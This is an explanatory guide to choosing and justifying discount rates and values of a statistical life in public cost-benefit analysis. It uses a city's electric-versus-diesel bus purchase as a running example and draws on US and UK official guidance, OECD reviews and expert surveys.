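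Some economists doubt that the value of a dollar can be compared between richer and poorer people. Cordes argues that the claim that extra income matters less to richer people rests on views about what seems reasonable rather than on evidence, and need not hold between different individuals. Cordes made this argument against equity weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. It also applies to ηg, because over a century the people who pay and the people who benefit are different individuals. An analyst who rejects equity weights for this reason will find it hard to justify discounting future people's benefits on the grounds that they will be richer.

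### Rates that decline over time

Weitzman's averaging of two discount rates, described in the previous section, gives a rate that falls as the horizon gets longer. Suppose 1% and 5% are equally likely to be the right rate for all time. The present value of $100 then depends on when it is received, as follows.

| Years until the $100 arrives | Value today at 1% | Value today at 5% | Average | Single rate that gives the average |
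|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $90.53 | $61.39 | $75.96 | 2.8% |
| 50 | $60.80 | $8.72 | $34.76 | 2.1% |
| 100 | $36.97 | $0.76 | $18.87 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $13.67 | $0.01 | $6.84 | 1.4% |

Nobody in this example becomes more patient. The 5% rate simply contributes less and less to the average.

The rate declines only if the uncertainty lasts. If a coin toss set the rate at 1% or 5% each year, good and bad years would largely cancel out and the single rate would stay just under 3% forever. Whether rates should decline therefore depends partly on how long periods of fast or slow growth last. Freeman and Groom examined UK consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found too little persistence in the raw data to justify much of a decline. They found a larger decline only when they allowed for a possible lasting shift to slower growth, which many of their survey respondents expected. Even then, the safe rate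 fell by only 0.75 percentage points over a century.

The choice of what to average also needs a defence. A dollar invested today grows in a hundred years to $2.70 at 1% and $131.50 at 5%. The average is $67.10, equivalent to a rate of 4.3%, so the high rate now dominates. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out this puzzle in 2004. Gollier and Weitzman largely resolved it in 2010 by accounting for how much people would value the money in each case. Roughly, a world in which investments return 5% for a century is very rich, so extra dollars matter less there. With that correction, the discount rate again declines as the time horizon lengthens.

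A declining schedule can also lead a government to reverse a decision without any new information. Suppose the rate is 3% for the first thirty years from the date of the analysis and 2.5% after that. An analyst in 2026 discounts from 2061 back to 2060 at 2.5%, but an analyst in 2055 will use 3% for the same year. A project that narrowly passes today could fail in 2055 even if the forecasts are identical.

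### Surveys and compromises

Since none of these arguments is decisive, some researchers have surveyed experts. Nesje and colleagues identified 46 philosophers who had published on discounting and got replies from 29. They asked the same questions as an earlier survey of economists, which 197 of 627 had answered. Both groups recommended a rate for effects more than a century away.

The philosophers' median discount rate was 2.4% and the economists' was 2.0%, but both groups had a mean of 2.27%. When the survey also asked for a range of acceptable rates, all but one of the philosophers who answered and 77% of the economists included 2%.

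Philosophers and economists reached similar rates for different reasons. The philosophers' median values were 0.075% for δ and 1.25 for η, while the economists' were 0.5% and 1. Under the Ramsey rule, both pairs give a discount rate of roughly 2% if growth is 1.5%. If growth stops, they give about 0.1% for philosophers and 0.5% for economists, so part of the agreement depends on a growth forecast. Philosophers also gave ethical considerations more weight relative to market returns, an average of 78.5% compared with 61.5% for economists.

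Only 15 of the 29 philosophers gave any numbers, and only 11 gave a discount rate. Several thought that the standard framework could not express what they believed about fairness. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups, but with only 11 philosophers it would have missed even quite a large difference.

Nesje and colleagues also ran an updated version of DICE with the experts' parameters. Using each group's median δ and median η gave a social cost of carbon in 2020 of $219 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists, but no philosopher in the survey held that combination of values. When the researchers instead ran the model once for each expert and took each group's median result, they got $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists. The two groups' figures are close under either method, but the second method roughly halves the carbon price.

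A survey like this is good evidence of what experts think, but weaker evidence of which rate is right. Glaciologists' predictions of when a glacier will disappear can be tested, and their past predictions give some idea of how far to trust them, but no event in 2126 will show that a 2% discount rate was too low. The experts surveyed have also read much of the same literature, so their answers are far from independent, and Nesje and colleagues note that economists have no special expertise in ethics. Still, the survey means that anyone who wants to use 7% for effects a century away should explain why most specialists are wrong.

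It is also easy for an AI-generated analysis to count the same opinion twice. Freeman and Groom wrote the UK review and co-wrote the philosophers' survey with two others, so citing both as independent support for a rate near 2% overstates the evidence.

Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to Disagree on Climate Policy*, do not look for a correct δ at all. They treat different values as legitimate opinions and combine them. Each person gets a weight, and an imaginary planner maximises the weighted sum of everyone's wellbeing, discounted at each person's own δ. In the simplest case, where η is 1, the group's δ after t years is

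δ(t) = Σ wᵢδᵢe^(−δᵢt) / Σ wᵢe^(−δᵢt)

where δᵢ is the value held by person i and wᵢ is that person's weight. If half the group thinks δ should be 0 and half thinks 3%, the group's value starts at 1.5%, falls to 0.5% after fifty years and is about 0.1% after a hundred. The arithmetic is the same as with uncertain rates, but here nobody is uncertain. Impatient people care little about what happens in a century, so the planner lets the patient ones decide it.

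This is an attractive way to settle a dispute without declaring a winner, although for climate policy the patient side gets most of what it wants. In the model, the impatient get to consume more early on in exchange, but a real carbon tax would not give them that compensation. Somebody also has to choose whose opinions to include and how to weight them. Equal weights for published economists would give a different rate from equal weights for all citizens.

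### Official rates in the United States and the UK

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, has mostly based its discount rates on market rates. These are its default rates for regulatory analysis, all adjusted for inflation.

| Guidance | Default rate |
|---|---|
| First guidelines | 10% |
| 1992 | 7% |
| Circular A-4, 2003 | 3% and 7% |
| Draft revision, April 2023 | 1.7% |
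| Final revision, November 2023 | 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s |
| Since 2025 | 3% and 7% |

OMB's two discount rates from 2003 reflect different views of where a rule's costs fall. If a rule mainly displaces private investment, society loses the return on that investment, about 7%. If it mainly reduces household consumption, the relevant rate is what savers earn on safe assets, which OMB put at about 3%. Agencies report results at both rates for a rule that does both.

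The 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell attributes this to advances in the economics literature. Economists had come to prefer counting the lost investment as a cost. Suppose a rule costs $100 million, $40 million of which would have been invested, and each dollar of investment eventually yields consumption worth $1.20 today. The analyst then enters a cost of $108 million and discounts everything at the lower rate. Cordes considers this the correct method in principle but hard to apply consistently.

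Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft Circular A-4, thought its 1.7% discount rate was too precise and possibly too low. Cordes suggested about 3%, with 2% as a low value and 4% or 5% as a high one. OMB raised the rate to 2% in the final version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

The revision lasted little more than a year. In January 2025, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB's director to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text. As of December 2026, an agency analysing a regulation therefore has to report results at both 3% and 7%. The city's buses would have a net present value of +$1.8 million at 3% and −$8.1 million at 7%, so the two rates would lead to opposite recommendations. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies may add a lower rate as a further test.

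A search for the current federal discount rate can easily turn up the wrong document. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes rather than regulations, and Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, replaced its 2023 version with the 1992 one. OMB (2026) warns that the rates in one of the circular's appendices are for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, and do not apply to regulatory analysis or to the cost-benefit analysis of public investment. That appendix looks like the most up-to-date source because it gets new rates every year.

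Software can also change the rate without the user noticing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a free tool, COBRA, for estimating the health benefits of cleaner air. After the executive order, the agency changed the tool's recommended discount rate and removed a link to the 2023 guidance, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Two COBRA results from different years may therefore differ because of the discount rate, even if the change in air quality is the same.

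The UK builds its rate from the Ramsey rule. The old rate of 3.5% was the sum of 0.5% for δ, 2% for growth (with an η of 1) and 1% for catastrophic risk. (Cordes reports the UK's δ as 1.5%, apparently by including the 1% for catastrophic risk.) The government lowered the headline rate to 3% in the October 2026 Budget (University of York, 2026).

Freeman and Groom's 3% rate shows how many judgements can go into a small change. They cut the growth forecast to 1.5%, which lowered the rate by half a percentage point, and raised η to 1.25, which reversed most of that reduction. They then added an allowance for rare economic disasters, which took off another half a point and brought the safe rate to 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with market yields and other evidence, and added the 1% for risk.

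The Treasury also said it wanted the cut to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", according to Parashuraman, a Reuters reporter. If the old rate was too high, such projects were getting an unfair hearing. But wanting to approve more of them does not show that the rate was too high, and defending a rate this way would be circular.

Lowering the rate also raises the present value of future costs. The UK has agreed to pay Mauritius for 99 years under a treaty on the Chagos Islands. An opposition MP asked how the new rate affected the total. The government answered, in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only the calculation of their present value had changed. The present value of 99 such payments is about £2.8 billion at a constant 3.5% and about £3.2 billion at 3%.

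For effects more than thirty years away, Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5%, and 2.25% after year 75. On that schedule, £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £78,000 now, compared with £52,000 at a constant 3%. They also recommended a starting rate of 1.5% for projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. At 1.5%, a benefit of £100 million in thirty years is worth £64 million today, compared with £41 million at 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so analysts should take these rates from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, updated October 2026), not from the review.

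One recommendation was to stop testing results at other discount rates. Freeman and Groom argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that a project's fairness to later generations should be discussed separately, using a year-by-year list of undiscounted effects. A single rate makes projects comparable and stops departments from choosing whichever rate suits them, but it also hides how close a decision was. Publishing the breakeven rate next to the official result would show this without letting anyone choose a different rate, and readers could calculate the breakeven rate themselves from the year-by-year list.

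### The social cost of carbon

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so one more ton causes damage for centuries, and that damage tends to grow with the economy. Suppose a ton causes $1 of damage next year and 1.5% more each year after that, forever. The present value is 1/(r − 0.015), which comes to $18 at a discount rate of 7%, $67 at 3% and $200 at 2%. Cutting the rate from 3% to 2% triples the total because it shrinks the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of damage from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5.

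Official estimates are similarly sensitive to the discount rate. Nesje and colleagues report that when the first Trump administration recalculated the social cost of carbon, raising the rate from 3% to 7% reduced the estimate by a factor of seven within the same model. New York State raised its estimate from $40 a ton to $125 by using 2% instead of 3%. The EPA's 2023 estimates for a ton emitted in 2020 were $120 at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Changing the rate by half a percentage point therefore affects the estimate more than many revisions to climate science would.

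In May 2025, OMB told US agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas damages unless the law plainly requires it, so few federal analyses should now need a social cost of carbon. Analysts elsewhere still need one, and an AI system asked for it should state the discount rate behind any figure it gives.

### Writing the justification

Many analyses defend their discount rate with a single citation. If the analyst has to follow official guidance, citing it is a good reason for using the rate, provided the citation gives the version and date and the guidance covers this kind of analysis. But readers may not share the values behind the guidance, so the analyst shouldn't rely on the citation to claim that the policy is worthwhile. Readers need to know whether the rate came from markets or from the Ramsey rule, whether it already allows for inflation and risk, and which years it applies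 to.

An analyst who builds a rate from the Ramsey rule should give δ, η and g separately, with a reason for each, and say which are value judgements. The growth forecast should match the one used elsewhere in the analysis. Freeman and Groom found that some UK departments forecast benefits using a different growth rate from the one in the discount rate. Any equity weights should use the same η as the discount rate, or the analyst should explain the difference.

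A justification should also include the best case for a different rate, and the rate at which the advice changes. It is best to write it before calculating the results, because a rate is easy to rationalise once the answer is known. For the city's buses, a short paragraph would be enough:

> This analysis discounts inflation-adjusted amounts at 2.4% a year, with no addition for risk. The rate is based on a forecast that incomes will grow by 1.5% a year and on two value judgements. The first is that wellbeing counts for 0.5% less with each year of delay, because people generally prefer benefits sooner and mostly the same residents will pay for the buses and benefit from them. The second is that an extra dollar is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income (η = 1.25). At 2.4%, electric buses come out $3.7 million ahead of diesel, but diesel comes out ahead at rates above about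 3.6%. Readers who think public money should earn as much as private investment would use about 7%, and at that rate the city should buy diesel.

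## Choosing and defending a value for reduced risk of death

The sample justification for the city's buses contains reasons for the discount rate of 2.4% but none for the VSL of $10 million. At that discount rate, electric buses beat diesel only if the VSL is above about $8.0 million. Published figures fall both above and below that threshold, so the city needs to justify its VSL too.

An analyst can usually find an official central figure for the value of a statistical life, but somebody still has to decide whether preventing a death at 80 should count as much as preventing one at 30, whether richer people's safety should be worth more, and whether people's fears should affect the value.

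### What the number means

Until the 1960s, economists usually valued an early death by the lost earnings, which made a pensioner's death worth almost nothing. In a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", the economist Thomas Schelling argued for asking what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. He distinguished the death of a known person from a statistical death. Strangers will send money for a named child who needs an operation, but few notice when a cut to hospital budgets makes everyone slightly more likely to die. Rules on soot or road safety change small risks for many people, and nobody knows in advance whose death they will prevent.

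Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from soot this year, and that each would pay $120 to remove it. Removing the risk would prevent one death on average, and the $12 million they would pay in total is the value of a statistical life (VSL).

The $12 million figure does not mean that any of these people has agreed to die for that sum. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the agency's public explanation of the concept, stresses that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It also does not measure what a person is worth to their family or how much rescuers should spend to save a trapped miner.

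The agency once proposed replacing the name, because it misleads people, with "value of mortality risk reduction" and stating the value per micro-risk, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $12 million is $12 per micro-risk. The new name never caught on, but the unit is useful because readers can ask themselves whether they would pay $12 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

### Wages and surveys

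Most of the evidence behind US figures comes from wages. Researchers compare the pay of workers whose jobs carry different risks of death, after allowing for education, experience and other things that affect pay. If a job with an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 pays $1,000 more a year, the implied VSL is $10 million.

Wage-based estimates are attractive because they reflect real choices by workers. But the method assumes that workers knew the risks and had other jobs to choose from. If someone takes a dangerous job for little extra pay because it is the only one in town, that choice lowers the estimated VSL even though the person cares no less about safety. This is one reason critics such as the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, object that wage-based figures contain hidden value judgements.

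Wage studies also leave out children and pensioners, and they mostly measure the risk of sudden accidents, whereas soot kills slowly, through heart and lung disease. *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation*, a chapter of a 2025 OECD review, discusses these limits. It also describes an Australian study that got VSLs of A$9.7 million and A$34.9 million from the same data by changing the statistical model.

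The main alternative is a stated-preference survey, in which respondents say what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, or choose between programmes with different costs and risks. Researchers can survey pensioners and ask directly about cancer or air pollution. The main weakness is that respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state.

Respondents also struggle with small probabilities. Somebody who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk should pay nearly $300 to avoid a 3-in-10,000 risk. If they offer only $150 to avoid the larger risk, the implied VSL falls from $1 million to $500,000 just because the researcher asked about a different risk. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* found that, across the survey literature, the VSL is lower when the question describes a larger risk reduction.

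The resulting estimates vary widely. OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL* covers 3,963 of them, from 276 studies. In 2022 dollars, their mean is $7.8 million, their median is $5.0 million and their standard deviation is $9.0 million. Surveys average $7.1 million and studies of actual behaviour $8.4 million, a smaller difference than one might expect. Data cleaning can matter more. The OECD dropped the most extreme 1.4% of estimates from recent surveys, which lowered their mean from $60 million to $7.3 million.

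Published estimates may also be a biased sample, because researchers are less likely to report a negative or statistically insignificant VSL. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles (2012), in *Are estimates of the value of a statistical life exaggerated?*, concluded that correcting for this bias cuts the average wage-based estimate by 70% to 80%. *Publication Selection Biases in Stated Preference Estimates* attributes about 90% of the mean published survey estimate to the same bias.

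The city should buy diesel if corrections that large apply to the official US figures, but they may not. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) reports a US average VSL of $12.0 million after correcting for publication bias, and only a somewhat higher figure without the correction. It uses wage studies with better data, from a census of fatal injuries at work. The size of the bias therefore seems to depend heavily on the choice of studies, and a citation to "the literature" does not support any particular VSL.

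### Official figures and their base years

US agencies set their own values. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now in force again, mentions academic estimates of $1 million to $10 million without specifying which to use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. The Transportation Department publishes its figure, which it updates for prices and incomes, in *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Kearsley (2026), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the values for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and EPA (2024) gives those for air and water rules.

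OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* recommends values for other countries, though governments need not adopt them. It also cites a review of Canadian studies that arrived at C$13 million, 60% above Canada's officially recommended value as of 2024, which was therefore about C$8.1 million.

| Figure | Central value | Prices of |
|---|---|---|
| US Transportation Department | $14.2 million | 2025 |
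| US HHS, for deaths prevented in 2026 | $14.1 million (range $6.6–21.5 million) | 2025 |
| US EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 |
| Canada, derived from the review | C$8.1 million (about US$5.9 million) | 2020 |
| OECD recommendation for the US | $8.5 million | 2022 |
| OECD recommendation for the EU | $8.4 million | 2022 |

The base years explain some of the differences. The Transportation Department's value is $3.5 million higher than the EPA's, but its figure for 2022 was $12.5 million, so about half of the gap comes from comparing different years.

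An AI system can easily mistake an old dollar figure for a current one. The EPA's explanatory page, last updated in January 2026, still gives the agency's value as $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is equivalent to $10.7 million in 2022 dollars after adjusting for inflation. An analysis that used $7.4 million as a current figure would lead the city to buy diesel when, at $10.7 million, it should buy electric.

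The EPA's number also rests on old evidence, which adjusting for inflation does not update. It comes from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991, five from surveys and the rest from wages, and Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes that the agency has not updated it with new research since 1997. In 2022 dollars, the estimates run from $1.3 million to $30.2 million. The EPA uses their mean. Using their median of about $8.6 million, an equally ordinary way to summarise the same studies, would lower the official value by a fifth.

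The Transportation Department and HHS use almost the same value of a statistical life, but their agreement is weaker confirmation of that value than it seems. The Transportation Department started from $9.1 million for 2012 and HHS from $9.0 million for 2013, and both have since raised their values for inflation and income growth. The HHS starting point was the middle of a range from $4.2 million to $13.7 million.

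Rich households can also pull an average above what a typical household would pay. The OECD therefore gives a second figure for a household with the median income, which for the United States is $6.8 million, or about 80% of the mean. The mean is defensible if the aim is to add up everyone's willingness to pay, and the median if the aim is to approximate what a majority would vote for. The buses pass the cost-benefit test with the OECD's mean but not with its median.

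Because people pay more for safety as they get richer, the VSL should rise over time if incomes do. HHS raises its VSL by 1.117% a year above inflation, from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. The sample justification for the buses is inconsistent because it assumes income growth of 1.5% a year to calculate the discount rate but holds the VSL at $10 million for fifteen years. If the VSL also grew by 1.5% a year, the net present value would be $5.9 million instead of $3.7 million.

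### Counting lives or years

A uniform VSL gives the same value to preventing the death of a student and of someone aged 85. The usual alternative is the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), which spreads a VSL over the years a person can expect to live. If each year has the same value and r is the discount rate, then for someone with L years left

VSLY = r × VSL / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

HHS starts from a 40-year-old, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. At a 3% discount rate, the formula converts $14.1 million into about $605,000 per year of life. HHS gets $611,000 because it also accounts for the chance of dying at each age.

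At a 7% discount rate, the HHS figure for a year of life is $1.03 million. The higher rate reduces the present value of future years, so each year has to be worth more for the total to reach $14.1 million. An analyst or AI system that combined the $1.03 million with a 3% discount rate would overstate the value of extra years by almost 70%.

The choice between the two measures can determine whether the electric buses' benefits exceed their costs. Suppose that the people saved from soot would otherwise have lived ten more years on average. At a 3% discount rate, ten years at $611,000 each are worth about $5.2 million today, and the buses' costs exceed their benefits by $6.8 million. With the full VSL of $14.1 million, the benefits exceed the costs by $9.1 million.

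US officials argued over this choice in 2003. The EPA was analysing Clear Skies, a proposal to cut emissions from power plants, and many of the people it would have protected were over 65. An alternative analysis valued a prevented death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for older people, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors*. The discount came from a 1982 British survey. The estimated benefits were $93 billion in the main analysis and $11 billion in the alternative.

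The senior discount, which critics blamed for that fall, cannot explain most of it. Even if everyone saved had been over 70, replacing the EPA's then-standard VSL of $6.1 million with $2.3 million would have left benefits of at least $35 billion, so the alternative must have changed other assumptions too.

After protests from older people and public health groups, the head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, announced on 7 May that the agency would stop using the discount, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*. On 30 May John Graham, who oversaw regulatory review at the White House and had reportedly urged the discount, told all agencies that recent data did not support it. Circular A-4, as issued that September, says that the VSL should not vary with age. It suggests that agencies also show results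 with a VSLY, and use a larger VSLY for older people, but doesn't specify how much larger.

Graham's reason was about evidence, so better evidence could in principle have brought the discount back. But even if a perfect survey had shown that people over 70 would pay 37% less for safety, many of the protesters would have denied that the government should therefore protect older people less.

The evidence on how the VSL changes with age remains unclear. Older people have fewer years to gain but often more savings to spend, so theory does not predict whether the VSL should rise or fall. In the wage data that Kniesner and Viscusi use, it rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. A constant VSLY does not fit that pattern because it would make the VSL highest for the youngest workers. The data also stop at 62, before the ages at which most deaths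 from air pollution occur.

There was a similar dispute over whether to use a higher VSL for children. A newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old, and in 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) adopted a doubled VSL for children. The agency withdrew it in February 2026, citing weak evidence, conflict with other federal guidance and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation (CPSC 2026). Evidence from what parents spend to protect their children is mixed. Kniesner and Viscusi describe one study of car seats that implied a VSL of $1.4 million for young children and another that implied $6.4 million to $11.5 million, which is within the range for adults who wear seat belts. The OECD recommended a premium of 50% to 100% for children in 2012 but dropped it in 2025.

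Equal treatment can mean counting every death equally, with a single VSL, or every year of life equally, with a single VSLY. The VSLY is clearly better for very short extensions of life. If a drug gives dying patients one extra month, valuing that month at $14.1 million per patient would justify almost any price, while the HHS life-year value gives about $51,000. Kniesner and Viscusi would use the VSLY there and the same VSL for all ages in most other cases. This compromise is reasonable, but it needs a cutoff, which could affect how air pollution deaths are valued because some of the people who die were already very ill.

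Most COVID-19 deaths were among older people, so the results of cost-benefit analyses depended heavily on how they treated age. The OECD cites a US analysis in which the average value of a prevented death was $10.6 million with a uniform VSL, $8.3 million with a VSL that peaked in middle age and $4.5 million with a constant VSLY. The choice affected whether social distancing appeared worthwhile.

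Some analyses go further and count a year in poor health as worth less than a healthy one. HHS values a quality-adjusted life-year at $726,000 at a 3% discount rate and uses that value for illness. Applying this measure to deaths would place less value on saving someone with a disability, which is why it has lost support in the United States.

An analyst who expects the benefits to go mainly to old or young people should therefore show both measures. If both lead to the same recommendation, age does not affect it. If they lead to different ones, the analyst should state the ages of those affected and which idea of equality the recommendation relies on.

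### Adjusting for income and country

Most countries have few VSL studies of their own, so analysts borrow a figure from elsewhere and adjust it for income. They use the income elasticity of the VSL, ε, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%:

VSL in country A = VSL in country B × (income in A / income in B)^ε

If ε is 1, people everywhere give up the same share of their income for a given gain in safety. If it is 1.5, poorer people give up a smaller share, presumably because food and rent come first.

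Suppose income per person in a poor country is one twentieth of the US level, and the analyst starts from the OECD's US value of $8.5 million.

| ε | VSL in the poor country |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.9 million |
| 1 | $425,000 |
| 1.5 | $95,000 |

The answer varies by a factor of 20 across this range of ε, and the OECD's estimates of ε span the whole range, though most are near 1. An analyst can reduce this variation by starting from a value for a country with a more similar income. For Tanzania, the OECD starts from a value for low- and middle-income countries and gets a VSL of $240,000 with ε = 1 and $127,000 with ε = 1.5.

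Grouping countries this way means that a country at the income threshold between the groups would have a VSL of $1.7 million if classed as high-income and $1.1 million if not. The OECD suggests averaging the two.

Many people find it offensive to value a death in Tanzania at $240,000 and one in Luxembourg at $19.2 million, the OECD's figure for that country. The best defence is that the same money might prevent more deaths if spent on something else. If a poor country's health ministry could prevent deaths in other ways for $425,000 each, spending $8.5 million to prevent one death from traffic fumes would mean failing to prevent twenty others. A government that used the American VSL could therefore make its own citizens less safe.

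This defence works when the people who benefit also pay, but not when a rich country's emissions cause deaths in a poor one. Nobody in the poor country is then choosing between clean air and clinics, so a lower VSL only makes harming poor people look cheap. The OECD still recommends different values for different countries as the default in international analyses, but accepts that a single value may suit joint EU policies and policies on air pollution or climate that affect several countries. Its population-weighted global average VSL is $2.7 million.

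*Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) offers interim values for use until the World Health Organization updates its methods. It says that analysts must also show how benefits and costs are distributed, because these values depend on income. A reader can then see how many deaths occur in each country before the analysis converts them into money.

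### Equity weights

Governments usually apply one VSL to everyone in their country. The EPA uses the same value regardless of income, although the reasoning that implies a lower value for Tanzania also implies a lower one for a poor neighbourhood along the bus route. For other effects, such as a new park or a shorter commute, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses what people would pay, so the preferences of people with more money count for more.

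Equity weights, which count a poorer person's dollar for more, correct for this. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 allowed US agencies to use them, though it did not require them, and suggested an η of 1.4:

weight = (median income / income of the group)^1.4

A dollar then counts as $2.64 if it goes to a household with half the median income, and as 38 cents if it goes to one with twice the median. The reinstated 2003 text has no such weights.

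The argument for distributional weights is that leaving them out is also a choice. An unweighted analysis gives every dollar a weight of 1, which is right only if a dollar does as much good for a millionaire as for a cleaner. Few people believe that, and a discount rate with a positive η is already based on the assumption that an extra dollar does less good for richer people.

One objection is that a regulation can pass a weighted analysis even if it is a very wasteful way of helping the poor. At an η of 1.4, a dollar to a household on half the median income counts for about 18 times as much as a dollar to one on four times the median, so a regulation that cost the richer household $100 and gave the poorer one $6 would pass. Taxes and benefits could deliver far more of the $100 to the poorer household, so many economists would leave redistribution to them. This is convincing if the government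 will actually make the transfer, but if it won't, rejecting the regulation leaves the poorer household with nothing.

Other objections concern the numbers. Cordes, the peer reviewer who doubted that anyone can compare the value of a dollar between people, would reject any η. Viscusi argued in a 2024 paper that the government's weights do not represent society's own preferences. Agencies often don't know who will ultimately pay for a rule, because a factory can pass its costs on to customers, workers or shareholders. An analyst who wants a particular answer could choose whichever assumption supports it. The OECD found no agreement on whether or how to use weights, and left them out.

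Applying equity weights to a uniform VSL can adjust for low income twice. Suppose the VSL is $12 million at the median income and proportional to income. People on half the median would then have a VSL of $6 million, which the weight of 2.64 raises to $15.8 million. If the analyst instead applies the weight to the uniform $12 million, the result is $31.7 million. The uniform value is already twice what these people would pay, so it already includes an implicit equity weight. An AI system that takes the VSL from one guidance document and the weights from another could easily make this mistake.

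A uniform VSL does not always help the poor, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out. Poor residents gain if the national government pays for the cleaner buses, but if they pay through higher fares, a high VSL can leave them paying for more safety than they would choose to buy. The analysis should therefore list benefits and costs by income group before applying any weights. It can then give the unweighted total and, if the weights change the advice, the weighted total with the value of η.

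### Feared risks and large risks

People do not treat all risks of death alike. Many would rather accept a risk they choose, such as skiing, than an equal one that a chemical plant imposes on them. Wage studies measure risks that workers at least partly chose, so their results may be too low for valuing reductions in pollution risk. The EPA lists eight features of risks that may affect how people value them, including whether a risk is voluntary, controllable, delayed or catastrophic. It finds no consensus on the direction or size of these effects, and advises against adjusting the main estimate for them.

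Cancer is the best candidate for a higher value. In most of the OECD's statistical models, studies that mention cancer produce VSLs about $2 million higher. The EPA describes the evidence for a cancer premium as sufficient on its explanatory page, but its 2024 guidance keeps a single value. The OECD also declines to recommend a premium, because cancers differ so much in how severe and treatable they are.

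Part of the premium probably reflects the long illness before death, which would be counted twice if the analysis also counted illness separately. The rest reflects dread, and whether dread should count is a value judgement. The argument for counting it is that fear makes people's lives worse, and a government that respects their choices about risk has no obvious reason to ignore it. The argument against is that money spent on the most frightening risks can't be spent on less frightening ones that kill more people. A review of Chinese surveys recommended 11.64 million yuan for deaths from health risks and 1.68 million for deaths in traffic, so a ministry that followed it would pay about seven times as much to prevent a death from disease as to prevent one on the road.

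The size of the risk raises a different problem, which is mathematical. A VSL measures how much money people would exchange for a tiny change in risk, and that rate changes as the risk grows. Suppose that someone has $2 million to spend over a lifetime, gets no utility from money after death, and has a utility of wealth proportional to W^(1/6). For very small risks this person's VSL is $12 million. The most they would pay to remove a risk p is the x that solves

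(W − x)^(1/6) = (1 − p) × W^(1/6)

A similar equation gives the smallest payment for which they would take the risk on.

| Risk of death | $12 million × risk | Would pay to remove it | Would need to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| 1 in 100 | $120,000 | $117,000 | $124,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.2 million | $0.94 million | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 2 | $6 million | $1.97 million | $126 million |

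Multiplying the value of a statistical life (VSL) by the change in risk works well for changes up to about 1 in 100. This covers almost all regulations, since the EPA's rules typically lower yearly risks by at most 1 in 1,000. For large risks, multiplying overstates what people would pay to avoid the risk, because they can't pay more than they have, and understates the compensation they would demand to accept it, which grows without limit as death becomes certain. Economists disagreed about COVID-19 for this reason. According to the OECD, some thought a standard VSL overstated the losses because the risks were no longer tiny, and others thought it understated them because people would have needed more compensation to accept such risks.

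The same problem arises in valuing disasters that could kill a large share of a population. Multiplying $12 million by 340 million Americans gives about $4,000 trillion, more than a hundred times what the country produces in a year. Nobody could pay that sum, so it does not measure willingness to pay. An analysis of such a disaster should give the probability and the number of deaths, and explain the assumptions behind any dollar value.

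### Objections to pricing life

Some critics reject putting any monetary value on reduced risk of death. In their 2004 book *Priceless*, the economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argue that lives cannot be priced. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a little extra danger is making a decision about a job, not about how much a factory may save by poisoning its neighbours. Describing pollution deaths as a risk that people could pay to avoid also hides that somebody else is causing them. If the neighbours have a right not to be harmed, it seems wrong to begin by asking how much they would pay to avoid the harm.

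The philosopher John Broome raised a more technical objection in 1978. Suppose a project will kill one of a thousand people, and nobody knows which one. Each might accept a modest payment for a 1-in-1,000 risk, so the project would pass a cost-benefit test. If the victim were identified the day before work began, that person would probably refuse any sum, and the project would fail, even though neither the project nor the number of deaths had changed. Broome concluded that the low value came only from ignorance, and that ignorance is a poor basis for valuing a death.

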